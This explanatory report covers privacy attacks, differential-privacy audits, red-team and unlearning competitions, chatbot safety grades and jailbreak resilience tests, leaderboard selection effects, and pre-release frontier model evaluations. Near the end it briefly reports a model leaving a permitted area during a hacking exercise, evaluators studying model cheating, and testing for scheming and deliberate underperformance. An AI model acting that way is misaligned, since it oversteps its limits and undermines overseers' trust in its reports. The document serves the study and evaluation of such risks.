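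According to Georgia Tech's *Nokia Announces 2020 Bell Labs Prize Winners* (2020), the judges looked for a credible proof of concept and chose winners for their "demonstrated disruptive potential". InstaHide arguably met both criteria, because models trained well on the encoded images and a secure version would have been very useful. Neither criterion required anyone to attack the entries, so the judging couldn't support the announcement's claim that InstaHide will let people share data "without sacrificing privacy or compromising security". The attack had already refuted that claim.

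Princeton University's announcement of 22 December, *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team* (Schultz, 2020), didn't mention the attack. But it quoted Arora calling InstaHide "probably a first-cut solution", and his colleague Zhao Song saying that the team was still working out how secure it was.

In a revised version of their paper, Huang and colleagues accept that the attack recovers their challenge images but argue that its reach is limited because it needs the encodings themselves. In federated learning, where each hospital trains on its own computers and shares only model updates, an attacker would first have to reconstruct the encodings from those updates. Huang and colleagues add that the attack's running time grows with the cube of the dataset's size, which could make large datasets impractical to attack.

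These limits are real, but the paper also suggests organisations with little computing power could send their encodings to a central server, which would then have everything the attack needs. Carlini and colleagues describe another attack that needs only one encoding of an image, provided the attacker has the public images used for mixing. Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, found that randomly altering the images before encoding them defeats the original attack, but they then broke that version too.

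### What differential privacy proves

Carlini and colleagues also proved that no useful encoding can completely hide which of two datasets went into it, even if the datasets differ in only one example. The theorem guarantees an attacker a smaller advantage over guessing as the dataset grows, so it doesn't by itself show that a large dataset is at risk. Differential privacy doesn't completely hide the difference either, but it sets a numerical limit on how much an output can reveal.

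Let M be a program that uses randomness, such as one that publishes statistics after adding noise. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one includes a certain person and the other doesn't. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When ε (epsilon) is small, the output would have been almost as likely without the person's data, so it reveals little about them. The term δ is a small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails. Suppose an attacker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that someone's record is in the data. With δ at zero, the definition limits how sure the attacker can become:

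| ε | Largest ratio between the two probabilities (e^ε) | Highest confidence the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 4 | 55 | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

Differential privacy sets an upper limit on leakage, and actual leakage may be much lower. The limit holds whatever else the attacker knows and however much computing power the attacker has, which no contest could establish. But differential privacy doesn't stop people from learning facts about a population. If a study finds that smokers get more lung cancer, an insurer can apply the finding to a smoker who never took part.

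### Why average accuracy misleads

Membership inference is the attack that corresponds most closely to this definition. The attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership can itself be sensitive, for example if everyone in the data was a patient at an HIV clinic.

Suppose testers try two attacks on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Attack A flags 600 members and 400 non-members, so it classifies 60% of the 2,000 people correctly. Attack B flags only 50 members and one non-member. It classifies about 52% correctly, barely better than chance, because it misses nearly all the members. But 50 of the 51 people it flags are members.

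In practice, members may be rare among the candidates an attacker considers. If one in a hundred is a member, only about 1.5% of the people attack A flags will be members, compared with 34% for attack B. Attack B has clearly exposed some people, although its average accuracy makes it look harmless. Researchers therefore prefer to report the true-positive rate (the share of members that an attack flags) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members that it flags). Attack B's true-positive rate is 5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the program were differentially private with ε = 1 and δ = 0, no attack could have a true-positive rate above 0.27% at that false-positive rate.

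Privacy competitions differ in whether they require a proof, an attack or both:

| Competition | Proof required | Who attacked | What decided the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST differential privacy matches, 2018–19 | Differential privacy, checked by experts | Nobody | Accuracy of the output |
| US and UK privacy-enhancing technologies prizes, 2022–23 | Privacy arguments, assessed by judges | Red teams | Judges' scores and red-team results |
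| Microsoft membership inference competition, 2023 | None | Contestants | True-positive rate at a 10% false-positive rate |
| NeurIPS unlearning competition, 2023 | None | Organisers, with fixed attacks | Forgetting and accuracy |
| MIDST membership inference challenge, 2025 | None | Contestants | True-positive rate at a 10% false-positive rate |
| SemEval unlearning task, 2025 | None | Organisers, with a fixed attack | Forgetting, membership inference and general knowledge |

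### NIST's challenges

NIST wanted to help public-safety agencies publish useful data without exposing the people in it. *Challenge Design and Lessons Learned from the 2018 Differential Privacy Challenges* (Ridgeway, Theofanos and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest for written proposals, followed by three coding matches that ended in May 2019. Prizes totalled about $190,000. In the matches, entrants wrote programs that turned real records into synthetic data, which are artificial records with similar statistical patterns.

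Privacy was pass or fail. Entrants submitted a proof that their method was differentially private, and two expert reviewers checked each proof and the code that implemented it. The organisers also ran a quicker check during each match, and passing it multiplied an entrant's public score by 1,000. Topcoder, which hosted the matches, warned in *TCO19 NIST Differential Privacy 2* that passing this quick check was not an official certification. In the second match, nine teams reached the final stage and six passed the full review, four of them only after the whole panel discussed their entries.

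Contestants who passed were scored only on accuracy. One measure compared how often combinations of values occurred in three randomly chosen columns of the real and synthetic data. In the last match, which used US census records from 1940, another measure checked whether the synthetic data preserved income inequality and the gender pay gap in each city. Ryan McKenna of the University of Massachusetts won that match and $25,000, with 902,307 points out of a possible million. Simple methods based on counts generally did better than neural networks.

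A second-prize team from Purdue University recalls in *DPSyn* (2021) that NIST's history of choosing encryption standards by competition gave its 2018 privacy competition credibility. Cryptographers spent years attacking the candidates in the competition that chose the Advanced Encryption Standard, whereas in 2018 NIST relied on reviewers to find privacy flaws and offered no prize for breaking an entry. *Comparative Study of Differentially Private Synthetic Data Algorithms* (2019) later re-examined the entrants' output, again to measure how useful the data were.

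This made sense for a contest about methods with proofs, because a correct proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of. But reviewers can make mistakes. Ridgeway and colleagues report that a misleading function name led reviewers to see a violation where there was none. Years later, other researchers found a violation that the reviewers had missed.

### Auditing a proof

They found it by auditing, which uses membership inference to measure how much information a program leaks. Suppose auditors run a program 1,000 times on data that include a certain record and 1,000 times on the same data without it. After each run, they use an attack to predict from the output whether the data included the record. The prediction is yes for 300 of the runs with the record and 10 of the runs without it.

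The attack is apparently 30 times as likely to classify the record as present when it is present as when it is absent. When δ is zero, differential privacy limits this ratio to e^ε, so ε must be at least ln 30, or about 3.4. Allowing for chance variation in both counts lowers the figure to a little under 3, which still refutes a claim that ε is 1. The result is a lower bound, because a better attack might reveal more leakage.

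The number of runs limits what this method can show. If an attack made no mistakes in 1,000 runs of each kind, its true error rates could still be as high as 0.3% under the 3/n bound, so the auditors could conclude only that ε is at least ln(0.997 / 0.003), or about 5.8.

*What do you want from theory alone?* (Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2024) audited six programs for generating synthetic data. One was DPWGAN, a neural-network entry that had passed NIST's review and won a small prize. The audit found no violation when DPWGAN ran with its normal settings. When the researchers set it to process one record at a time and asked for ε = 0.1, the audit estimated that ε was 35.8. An estimate that high depends on an assumption about the form the leakage takes, but in practice it means the attack could almost always tell whether the target record was in the data.

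Annamalai and colleagues think the rule for stopping training causes the flaw. When a user asks for an ε below 0.7, the program uses the exact number of records to decide when to stop, so one extra person changes how long it trains. The setting that exposed the flaw is unusual, but NIST had published the winning code for others to use, who might well change the settings.

The audits also detected more ordinary bugs. An old version of the program DataSynthesizer added too little noise. At a claimed ε of 1, the audit measured 2.03, close to the true value of about 2. At a claimed ε of 10, the audit missed the same bug because the true value was too high for it to measure. Another library reused the same random seed, so its noise was the same every time and provided no privacy protection.

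The most common flaw, found in four of the six programs, was reading the range of possible values directly from the private data. If a hospital's oldest patient is 107 and the next oldest is 95, synthetic ages that run up to 107 reveal that the oldest patient is in the data. NIST had expressly let entrants determine the possible values from the private data in the last of its matches, so reviewers could have applied the rules perfectly and still passed a program with this flaw.

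A correct proof can also cover the wrong unit, such as each visit instead of each patient. Suppose a hospital protects each visit with ε = 0.5. For a patient who made 20 visits, the guarantee weakens to ε = 20 × 0.5 = 10, which is almost no protection. Ridgeway and colleagues write that their challenge left problems open, including how to handle data in which one person contributes a sequence of records. NIST then sponsored a contest on data that vary over time and place, for which HeroX (2021) announced $161,000 in prizes.

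Even when a proof is correct and covers the right unit, the program can leak a lot if ε is large. NIST scored entries at several values of ε, including 10 in the first match and 8 in the last, to make the problem manageable and to match values then in practical use. A company that adopts a winning program still has to choose ε, and a reader who learns only that the program is "differentially private" can't tell whether the company chose 0.1 or 10.

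### When an audit finds nothing

Audits can make a program look safer than it is. Annamalai and colleagues audited a version of MST, the method that grew out of McKenna's winning entry, at a claimed ε of 4. They measured a leakage of zero with an attack that used only the synthetic data, and 3.10 with one that also used the model's internal numbers. Both attacks tested the same program, so the weaker one had missed the leakage.

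Many developers of synthetic data use an even weaker test, which measures how close each real record is to its nearest synthetic one. In some of the experiments, this test was little better than guessing at identifying members, while another attack identified them almost perfectly. If Larkspur announced that its synthetic data had passed this test, customers would learn very little about their privacy.

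*Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM* (Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych, 2026) shows how much more a careful audit can reveal. Earlier audits of MST had found no leakage at ε = 1, partly because of how they chose the attack's threshold for a positive result. Ganev and colleagues trained 10,000 models, half on ten identical records and half on those ten plus one very different record. This is the hardest case to protect, since the extra record stands out as much as possible.

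The proof and the audit both expressed leakage as a single number, μ. The proof allowed a μ of up to 0.45, and the audit measured at least 0.43. Attacking a program with μ = 0.45 is as hard as guessing which of two bell curves a single number came from, when their centres are 0.45 standard deviations apart. The best possible guesser would be right about 59% of the time.

The measured leakage stayed within the limit, so the audit found no sign of a bug. The small gap between the two also means that the attack must have been nearly as strong as any attack could be, so a bug that caused much more leakage would probably have shown up. Few tests provide this kind of evidence that they can detect bugs. However, the main experiment used a simplified version of MST that skips choosing which columns to analyse together, so it mostly checks the part of the program that adds noise.

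### Privacy prizes with red teams

The American and British governments included attackers in their 2022–2023 competition for privacy-enhancing technologies. Entrants built federated-learning systems to detect suspicious payments between banks or to predict who would be infected in a pandemic. The governments chose 12 first-phase winners from 76 papers, according to NSF's *Winners Announced in First Phase of U.S.-UK Privacy-Enhancing Technologies Prize Challenges*, and offered $1.6 million in all. Most systems combined encryption with noise. All the data were synthetic, so the attacks put no real people's data at risk.

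According to DrivenData's *U.K. PETs Prize Challenge*, the British red teams had two months to study the finalists' papers and three weeks to attack the systems assigned to them, and the best team won £40,000. This arrangement answers several of Schneier's objections to cracking contests, because the attackers knew the design, the organisers assigned their targets, and the prizes rewarded rigour as well as success. Three weeks is still a short time to analyse several unfamiliar cryptographic systems.

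A British government press release, *At Summit for Democracy the United Kingdom and the United States announce*, says that the solutions' resilience to these attacks "determined the final winners". The published rules give the attacks a smaller role. Judges first scored the systems on several criteria, then used the red teams' findings to rank the best ones.

The red team that won the American contest came from ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. Two of its members, Dekoninck and Dimitrov (2023), write in *The Role of Red Teaming in PETs* that they significantly compromised every system they evaluated. Many designs were flawed because their builders had misunderstood what had to stay private or how the parties would interact. NIST's *U.S.-U.K. Privacy-Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenge* reports that the team's attacks in the banking task revealed with near-perfect accuracy whether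 a bank had flagged an account. It also reports that, in the pandemic task, the team showed that the systems predicted no better than models each organisation could have trained alone, with less risk to privacy.

That second finding matters because a system that reveals nothing and predicts nothing is perfectly private. Dekoninck and Dimitrov argue that red teams should therefore also test usefulness, and say that some of the systems they examined were fairly secure only because their predictions were almost random guesses.

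A non-disclosure agreement prevents the ETH team from saying which systems it broke or how. The American winners included teams from Rutgers University for the banking task and Carnegie Mellon University for the pandemic task. Outsiders can't tell whether the ETH team attacked either winner's system, or how serious any damage was. "Compromised" also covers a wide range of problems, since the team included poor trade-offs between privacy and usefulness among those it reported. A prize-winner could truthfully advertise that its system had gone through government red teaming, but customers couldn't find out what the red team found.

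### Competitions in attacking and forgetting

Microsoft's 2023 competition, held with the SaTML conference, gave contestants trained models and asked them to work out which records the models had learned from. Only some of the models used differential privacy. The organisers had trained the models themselves, so they knew every correct answer and didn't need the fallible judges that jailbreak contests depend on.

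The organizers ranked contestants by true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 10%. This is a better measure than average accuracy, but the 10% threshold is still lenient. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, even an attack that finds every member at that threshold will be wrong about roughly ten of every eleven candidates it flags. Testing at stricter thresholds requires far more data. For example, a tester with 100 non-members can't measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

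The 2025 MIDST challenge used the same score for attacks on diffusion models that generate synthetic tables. The winning team, from Carnegie Mellon, found that the best attacks designed for image generators failed on tables. It did better by training a small neural network to recognise records used in training from the size of the diffusion model's errors. Testers who tried only the well-known attacks would have concluded that these models leaked little.

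Unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of certain training records from a trained model, for instance after a user asks a company to delete their data. The company could retrain the model without those records, but that is expensive. In the 2023 NeurIPS unlearning competition, nearly 1,200 teams tried to find a cheaper way to remove the influence of some faces from a model that estimates age from photographs.

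The organisers' definition of success resembles differential privacy, but it compares a model that has unlearned a record with one trained without it. They ran each leading method hundreds of times, retrained hundreds of models from scratch, and used simple attacks to estimate an ε for each face that was meant to be forgotten. They then lowered the score of any method that left the model less accurate than the retrained ones.

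When the organisers re-evaluated the leading entries in 2024, the ranking remained largely stable under several variations of the test, and the best entries beat earlier methods. The methods' performance on other datasets varied. The estimates of ε are lower bounds, as in any audit, so a low estimate may mean that a method removed the data's influence well or that the attacks were too simple to detect what remained. The competition is therefore better evidence of how the methods rank against those attacks than of whether a user's photograph has been fully forgotten.

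The 2025 SemEval task applied unlearning to language models. Its final score averaged how well the model had forgotten certain documents, how well it resisted a membership inference attack, and how much general knowledge it retained. A team from Zhejiang University finished second of 26. It scored 0.944 out of 1 for forgetting but only 0.487 overall, so its other two scores must have added up to about 0.52. Models of the size it used usually score nearly 0.5 on the general-knowledge test, so its score for resisting membership inference was probably close to zero.

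A method can get such a low score by making the model forget too thoroughly. If the model assigns much lower probability to the deleted documents than to ordinary text it has never seen, an attacker can pick them out and learn what somebody asked the company to erase. The Zhejiang team itself concluded that the task's measures of copied text and membership were not enough to show that unlearning had succeeded.

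## Safety grades and rankings from outside bodies

A customer choosing a chatbot may not know how to interpret a true-positive rate or a median number of queries, so several outside bodies give many systems the same test and reduce the results to a grade or rank. Developers' own reports have seldom allowed such comparisons. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024.

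### How AILuminate turns replies into grades

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium, has documented its safety grades in unusual detail. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of its benchmark, which tests chatbots on 12 hazards: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, sexual content, and specialised advice on health, law, money or elections.

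Some of these categories are narrower than they sound. Medical advice passes if it comes with a disclaimer, even if it is wrong. A reply fails on privacy if it reveals sensitive facts about someone, such as a home address or a password. The privacy category doesn't cover what a company does with its customers' data, so Larkspur couldn't cite a good privacy grade as evidence that its assistant keeps email confidential.

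MLCommons paid three suppliers to write 24,000 prompts, which it divided into a practice set and an official set, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. It published a tenth of the practice set and keeps the official set secret. The prompts imitate users who ask openly for something harmful and users who know a few simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Each conversation ends after one reply. Ghosh and colleagues expect that an expert who adapted attacks to a particular model would get "a substantially higher unsafe rate".

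A group of language models rates the replies, and people check a small share of them. MLCommons doesn't disclose which models it uses or how it combines their ratings. A developer who knew both could run the same evaluation on its chatbot's replies and block every one that would fail.

A system's score is the percentage of its replies that violate the standard. Only the top grade has a fixed threshold. MLCommons bases the others on a reference score, which is the worse of the scores from the two best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The last column of the table shows what each grade would allow with a hypothetical reference score of 2%.

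| Grade | Violating replies allowed | Number out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of replies | 0 to 12 |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | 13 to 120 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 121 to 359 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate | 360 to 719 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 720 or more |

A system graded Excellent can therefore fail 12 times, and all 12 failures could be on weapons prompts, which would make its failure rate for that hazard 1.2%. MLCommons also grades each hazard separately, which would reveal such a cluster, but each of those grades is based on only 1,000 prompts. A system with no failures in 1,000 prompts would be graded Excellent for that hazard, although by the 3/n bound its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%, three times the threshold.

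MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 15 systems in its published English results, most of them from 2024. None is graded Excellent, four are Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Mistral Large appears twice, as Fair through the company's ordinary service and Good with a filter on its output, so MLCommons advises customers to look up the grade for the configuration they use. Companies that advertise a grade must keep the same model, instructions and safety features that MLCommons tested, and can be banned permanently if they don't. MLCommons cautions that even a good grade shows only that a system presents no more risk than the reference models within the scope of the test, "not that it is risk free".

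### Grades that depend on other systems

If Larkspur's assistant violates the standard in 0.9% of replies and the reference score is 2%, the assistant is Very Good. If better small models later bring the reference score down to 1%, the same assistant is only Good. Ghosh and colleagues intend this, because it raises expectations as the technology improves. But customers can't compare a grade with one from an earlier year, or tell from it how often the system fails.

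Grades depend heavily on the choice of reference. Google's Gemma 2 9B, which is small enough to serve as a reference model, was graded Very Good, meaning it had at most half as many violations as the reference score allowed. If MLCommons had used the better of its two reference models instead of the worse, every system's ratio would have at least doubled, and a system that matched the original reference would have dropped from Good to Fair or lower.

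Errors by the judging models also affect the grades. Ghosh and colleagues tuned the judges to miss as few violations as possible, which produces many false alarms. They argue that this does little harm because the reference models' replies trigger the same false alarms. But false alarms also shrink the measured gaps between systems, as they can in Gray Swan's contests. Suppose the reference models violate the standard in 2% of replies and Larkspur's assistant does so in 0.5%, which should earn it a Very Good. If the judges also flag 2% of acceptable replies, the measured rates are about 4% and 2.5%, and the assistant is graded only Good. A system with a true rate of 7% should be graded Poor, but its measured rate would be 8.9%, a little over twice the reference rate, and it would be graded Fair. No system could be graded Excellent, since even a flawless one would have a measured rate of 2%.

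AILuminate counts only violations, so a chatbot that refused every request would have none. The Safety Index, which the model-comparison firm Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026, avoids this problem. According to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers similar harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right reply is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where the right reply depends on context.

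Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without a separate safety filter, reasoning that a motivated attacker would use them in those forms. This is a sensible way to estimate misuse, but the ranking may understate the safety of an open-weight model that a business runs behind a good filter.

### The same prompts under attack

MLCommons later measured how much AILuminate scores worsen when users try to get around a model's safeguards. The test applies known tricks, such as role-play and encoded text, to MLCommons' 1,200 public prompts. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues call the difference between the scores with and without these tricks the "resilience gap".

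MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives results for 39 unnamed systems. Under attack, 29 dropped one grade, six dropped two, and four kept the same grade. None was graded above Good. The average safety score fell by 19.81 percentage points, according to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*.

The grade "Good" is generous. The charts mark scores of 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%. These are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 times about 15.4%, so they are presumably the grade thresholds for a reference score of 15.4%. In that case, a system could give violating replies to more than a fifth of the prompts and still be graded "Good".

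Customers can't use these results to choose a product, because the systems are anonymous. MLCommons also describes the judges' error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". It planned a full version for early 2026, but its website still lists the benchmark as a draft.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

A company that can test in private may try ten variants of a model and publish only the best score. If all ten are equally good, their scores differ only by chance. If this random variation follows a bell curve, the highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. With two variants the figure is 0.56, and with 27 it is about 2.

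If each variant really gives violating replies to 10% of prompts, its score on a 500-prompt test has a standard deviation of 1.34 percentage points, and the best of ten variants would score about 7.9% on average. On a 12,000-prompt test, the best would average 9.6%. Larger tests reduce the error from picking the best score, but grades can magnify it when scores are near a threshold. If each variant has a 20% chance of reaching the higher grade by luck, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten will reach it.

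The best-known evidence that companies choose which test scores to publish comes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare replies from two unnamed chatbots and their votes determine the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers could test many variants privately and choose which scores to publish. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. When the researchers entered two identical copies of a model, the copies got different scores, with other models ranked between them. Chatbot Arena measures popularity rather than safety, but a safety ranking with the same rules would have the same weakness.

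Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. Developers can use this data to train models that voters will like.

The Arena's operators replied that their policy on testing before release was public and open to all developers, and that fresh votes after release correct for early luck. The second point is sound, since a variant chosen on 3,000 votes that then collects 27,000 more keeps only a tenth of the margin it gained by luck. But fresh votes don't correct for a variant built to please voters. Meta's highly ranked Llama 4 entry, for example, was tuned for conversation and differed from the model that people could download.

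AILuminate's separate practice and official prompts offer some protection against lucky scores. A developer can try a hundred variants on the practice set, but a variant that does well there by luck has no advantage on the official prompts. The protection weakens if the developer can take the official test repeatedly. Ghosh and colleagues include a strict limit on the number of evaluations in a list of possible precautions, but mark it as not adopted.

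### Contaminated and saturated tests

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies, end up in a model's training data. The model can then learn to refuse those prompts while still answering others that are just as harmful. Testers usually guard against this by keeping their prompts secret, as Gray Swan does with its benchmark questions. But testing a model through its developer's service requires sending the secret prompts to the developer's computers. MLCommons holds some prompts in reserve so it can replace those in use.

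Keeping test questions secret also prevents outsiders from finding bad ones. Chouldechova and colleagues could spot the harmless dating-app request among "harmful" prompts only because those prompts were public.

In July 2026 NIST announced a programme for testing models on data their developers have never seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that researchers can contribute unpublished datasets and developers can volunteer models. The programme starts with quantum science, genomics and the analysis of public-safety video, so its first tests will measure ability rather than resistance to misuse. NIST cautions that performance on a few datasets may not predict performance elsewhere, and that publishing a result doesn't mean the government approves a product.

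A test is saturated when most systems get nearly perfect scores, so it can no longer distinguish between them. Reflection gave 13 open-weight models simulated tasks that had already reached the point of an unsafe action, and eight of the models never took that action. When a simulated user instead spent up to 15 turns trying to persuade the models to do harm, those same eight complied in 4.4% to 37% of cases. A company could have truthfully advertised a perfect score on the easier test for any of the eight.

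### Safety or general ability

A benchmark can be secret and difficult but still measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined dozens of models' results on ordinary ability tests into a capability score for each model, then checked how closely safety benchmark scores tracked it. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, closely tracked capability, but resistance to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, did not. A developer could therefore present a higher TruthfulQA score as progress in safety when it had only built a more capable model.

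A TruthfulQA score adds little to what a customer could learn from a ranking of ability. It still has some value, because a model that knows more may mislead people less often.

Low ability can also make a model look safe. In an MLCommons pilot with images, some open models seemed "safe by accident" because they hadn't understood the harmful request. Reflection makes a similar point about Nemotron 3 Ultra. Attackers seldom hijacked it in one test, but it completed only about a fifth of its tasks there even when nobody attacked it.

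*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, using a statistical method from school exam design. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and a factor the researchers call contextual harm. Passing several benchmarks that all measure strictness therefore adds little to passing one. About ten well-chosen questions were enough to reproduce the full score on several of the benchmarks. Such short tests would be easy to repeat, and the researchers showed that their method could detect when a company had changed the model behind its service.

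The three factors don't include how well a system withstands repeated attacks. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) argues that AILuminate and similar benchmarks understate the risk from persistent attackers because they stop after one turn. Cisco has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells AI security, but MLCommons acknowledges the same limit. Evaluators also don't yet have official guidance on what such scores mean. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) notes that the International Network's guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results.

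### How one developer reports outside tests

Reflection released the weights of its Beam model on 16 October 2026 (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Beam's technical report names the outside testers and includes some unflattering results, but the safety figures in the abstract come from Iris, the company's own test suite. On Iris, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones.

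Reflection also used Iris during Beam's safety training to see which changes helped, so Beam had an advantage over rivals whose developers hadn't seen the suite. A version of Iris now seems to be one of the five tests in Artificial Analysis' index, where it would give Beam the same advantage.

The table shows how Reflection presents the main outside tests.

| Tester | Version tested | What Reflection reports | What is missing |
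|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, automated attacks | "Our model", with testing throughout development | Attackers broke fewer than half of the biology and chemistry scenarios, but most scenarios in other areas | Which version produced the published figures |
| Gray Swan, public challenge | Beam in agent software meant for real use | Beam is taking part | Any result |
| Irregular, cyberattack skills | The model "in its tested form" | Success rates of 43% to 60% on types of single task, and no complete multi-step attack | The number of tasks and attempts |
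| Handshake and Mercor, red teaming | Training variants and the final model | 1,500 hours of work on 13 kinds of harm | What the testers found |

The report lists all of these under a heading about third-party tests before deployment. But that section also covers red teaming by Reflection's own staff, and the public challenge continued for more than two weeks after the weights were released. Handshake and Mercor also weren't entirely separate from the company's own testing, since both had supplied conversations for Iris.

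Some of the numbers are hard to interpret. Reflection gives 50 scenarios each for biology and chemistry, but its breakdowns by subject add up to 150. In another Gray Swan test, Beam "never" sent credentials to a fake address, but that result comes from only five trials, so the exact 95% upper bound on the true rate is 45%. Reflection does publish the worst result from this test. When Beam could complete a hacking exercise only by leaving the permitted area, it left in four of five trials.

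Reflection offers Beam for download, so anyone can retrain it to refuse less. The largest gap is that none of the outside tests in the report covers such a version. Their results on refusals apply only to Beam as Reflection released it.

### Grades for whole companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies rather than models. For the summer 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, its staff collected public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. Independent experts then gave letter grades in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got higher than a D for existential safety, which covers plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans.

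Krishan (2026) reports in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that seven experts graded nine companies in the summer 2026 edition. Anthropic again came first and led in five of the six areas, but the panel criticised it for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and an airstrike on a girls' school in Iran. According to Krishan, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, didn't know how the military had used the system, but said that even such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines because a human made the final decision.

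An overall grade can hide this kind of disagreement. On the usual American scale, a company with three As and three Fs averages a C, the same as a company with six Cs. People who care most about military use or existential safety need the separate grades and the panel's comments.

Critics can also object that the index rewards disclosure. A company that publishes a detailed safety plan may get more credit than one that takes the same precautions without publishing them, and the experts usually can't see whether a company follows its plan. The institute's own views about what companies should do may influence its choice of questions and experts, although companies can answer the questionnaire and readers can check the public evidence.

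Company grades cover things that no test of a model can measure, such as protection for whistleblowers, but they don't apply to other companies' products. If Larkspur built its assistant on an Anthropic model, it could truthfully advertise that its supplier ranked first for safety, even though nobody on the panel had examined the assistant.

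## Outside evaluations of frontier models before release

If Larkspur built its assistant on another company's model, its customers would depend partly on tests that outsiders ran before that model was released. These outside testers evaluate frontier models, the most capable of their time, mostly for abilities that could do serious harm. They often work to a tight deadline, under an agreement with the developer, on an unfinished model.

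### From contract to published summary

The assessor's contract largely determines what the public will learn. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require written approval for publication. They also make the output of unreleased models, the assessor's own findings and the terms of the agreement confidential. One excerpt makes an exception for non-commercial research results from a version that OpenAI has released to everyone, so an assessor who disliked OpenAI's edits might be able to repeat the work on that version. But the public version has its safeguards on, so the assessor couldn't directly repeat tests of what the model does without them.

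The next step is to decide what to test. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes working backwards from specific ways a model could contribute to harm. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the test prompts should be ones a novice would write. AISI also wants to define in advance which results would count as crossing a danger threshold, which would make a bad result harder to explain away.

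The developer then provides access, often to a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model saved during training. OpenAI has also given some assessors "helpful-only" models, which it trains to answer any request, and has let some read a model's written reasoning. Where necessary, it agrees not to retain test data, which helps keep confidential questions from leaking. Access can differ between testers of the same company's models. OpenAI says METR and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, have used written reasoning in evaluating its models since GPT-5. AISI lacked full access to this reasoning when it studied cheating by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

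AISI's 2024 pilot had three levels of testing. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A worrying or surprising result led to another week or two of manual work, including some expert red teaming. The most thorough level took several weeks and could include an uplift study, which measures whether people do a task better with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. AISI didn't yet know how often the quick tests would miss something that the slower ones would have found, and a miss could mean that the slower tests never took place.

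Before the final test, evaluators adjust their prompts and tools to get the model's best performance. They should do this on different questions from those in the final test, because models tend to score unusually well on questions used for tuning. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70% to 80% of the rest and keeping the remainder for the final result. On a 100-question test, that might leave 25. If the model gets 60% of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 19 percentage points, compared with about 10 if all 100 were used. Evaluators with small tests therefore have to choose between a less precise score and one that may be too high.

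Scoring is simplest in hacking tests, where a program checks whether the agent has found a hidden string of characters called a flag. For open-ended questions, AISI has a language model grade answers against criteria written by experts, and calibrates the grader using human experts' scores.

Finally, the company reviews what the evaluators want to publish. OpenAI includes its own summaries of outside evaluations in its system cards, and METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular have published longer reports after OpenAI reviewed them. A customer who wants to know how the testers reached a result can look for the longer report.

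### Who looks for what

Four evaluators feature often in discussions of frontier models:

| Evaluator | Type | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | UK government institute | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomy, safeguards, influence on people, misaligned behaviour |
| CAISSI | US government centre | Cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| METR | Non-profit | How long a task a model can complete alone, and risks of losing control of AI |
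| Apollo Research | Specialist evaluator | Scheming, deception and deliberate underperformance |

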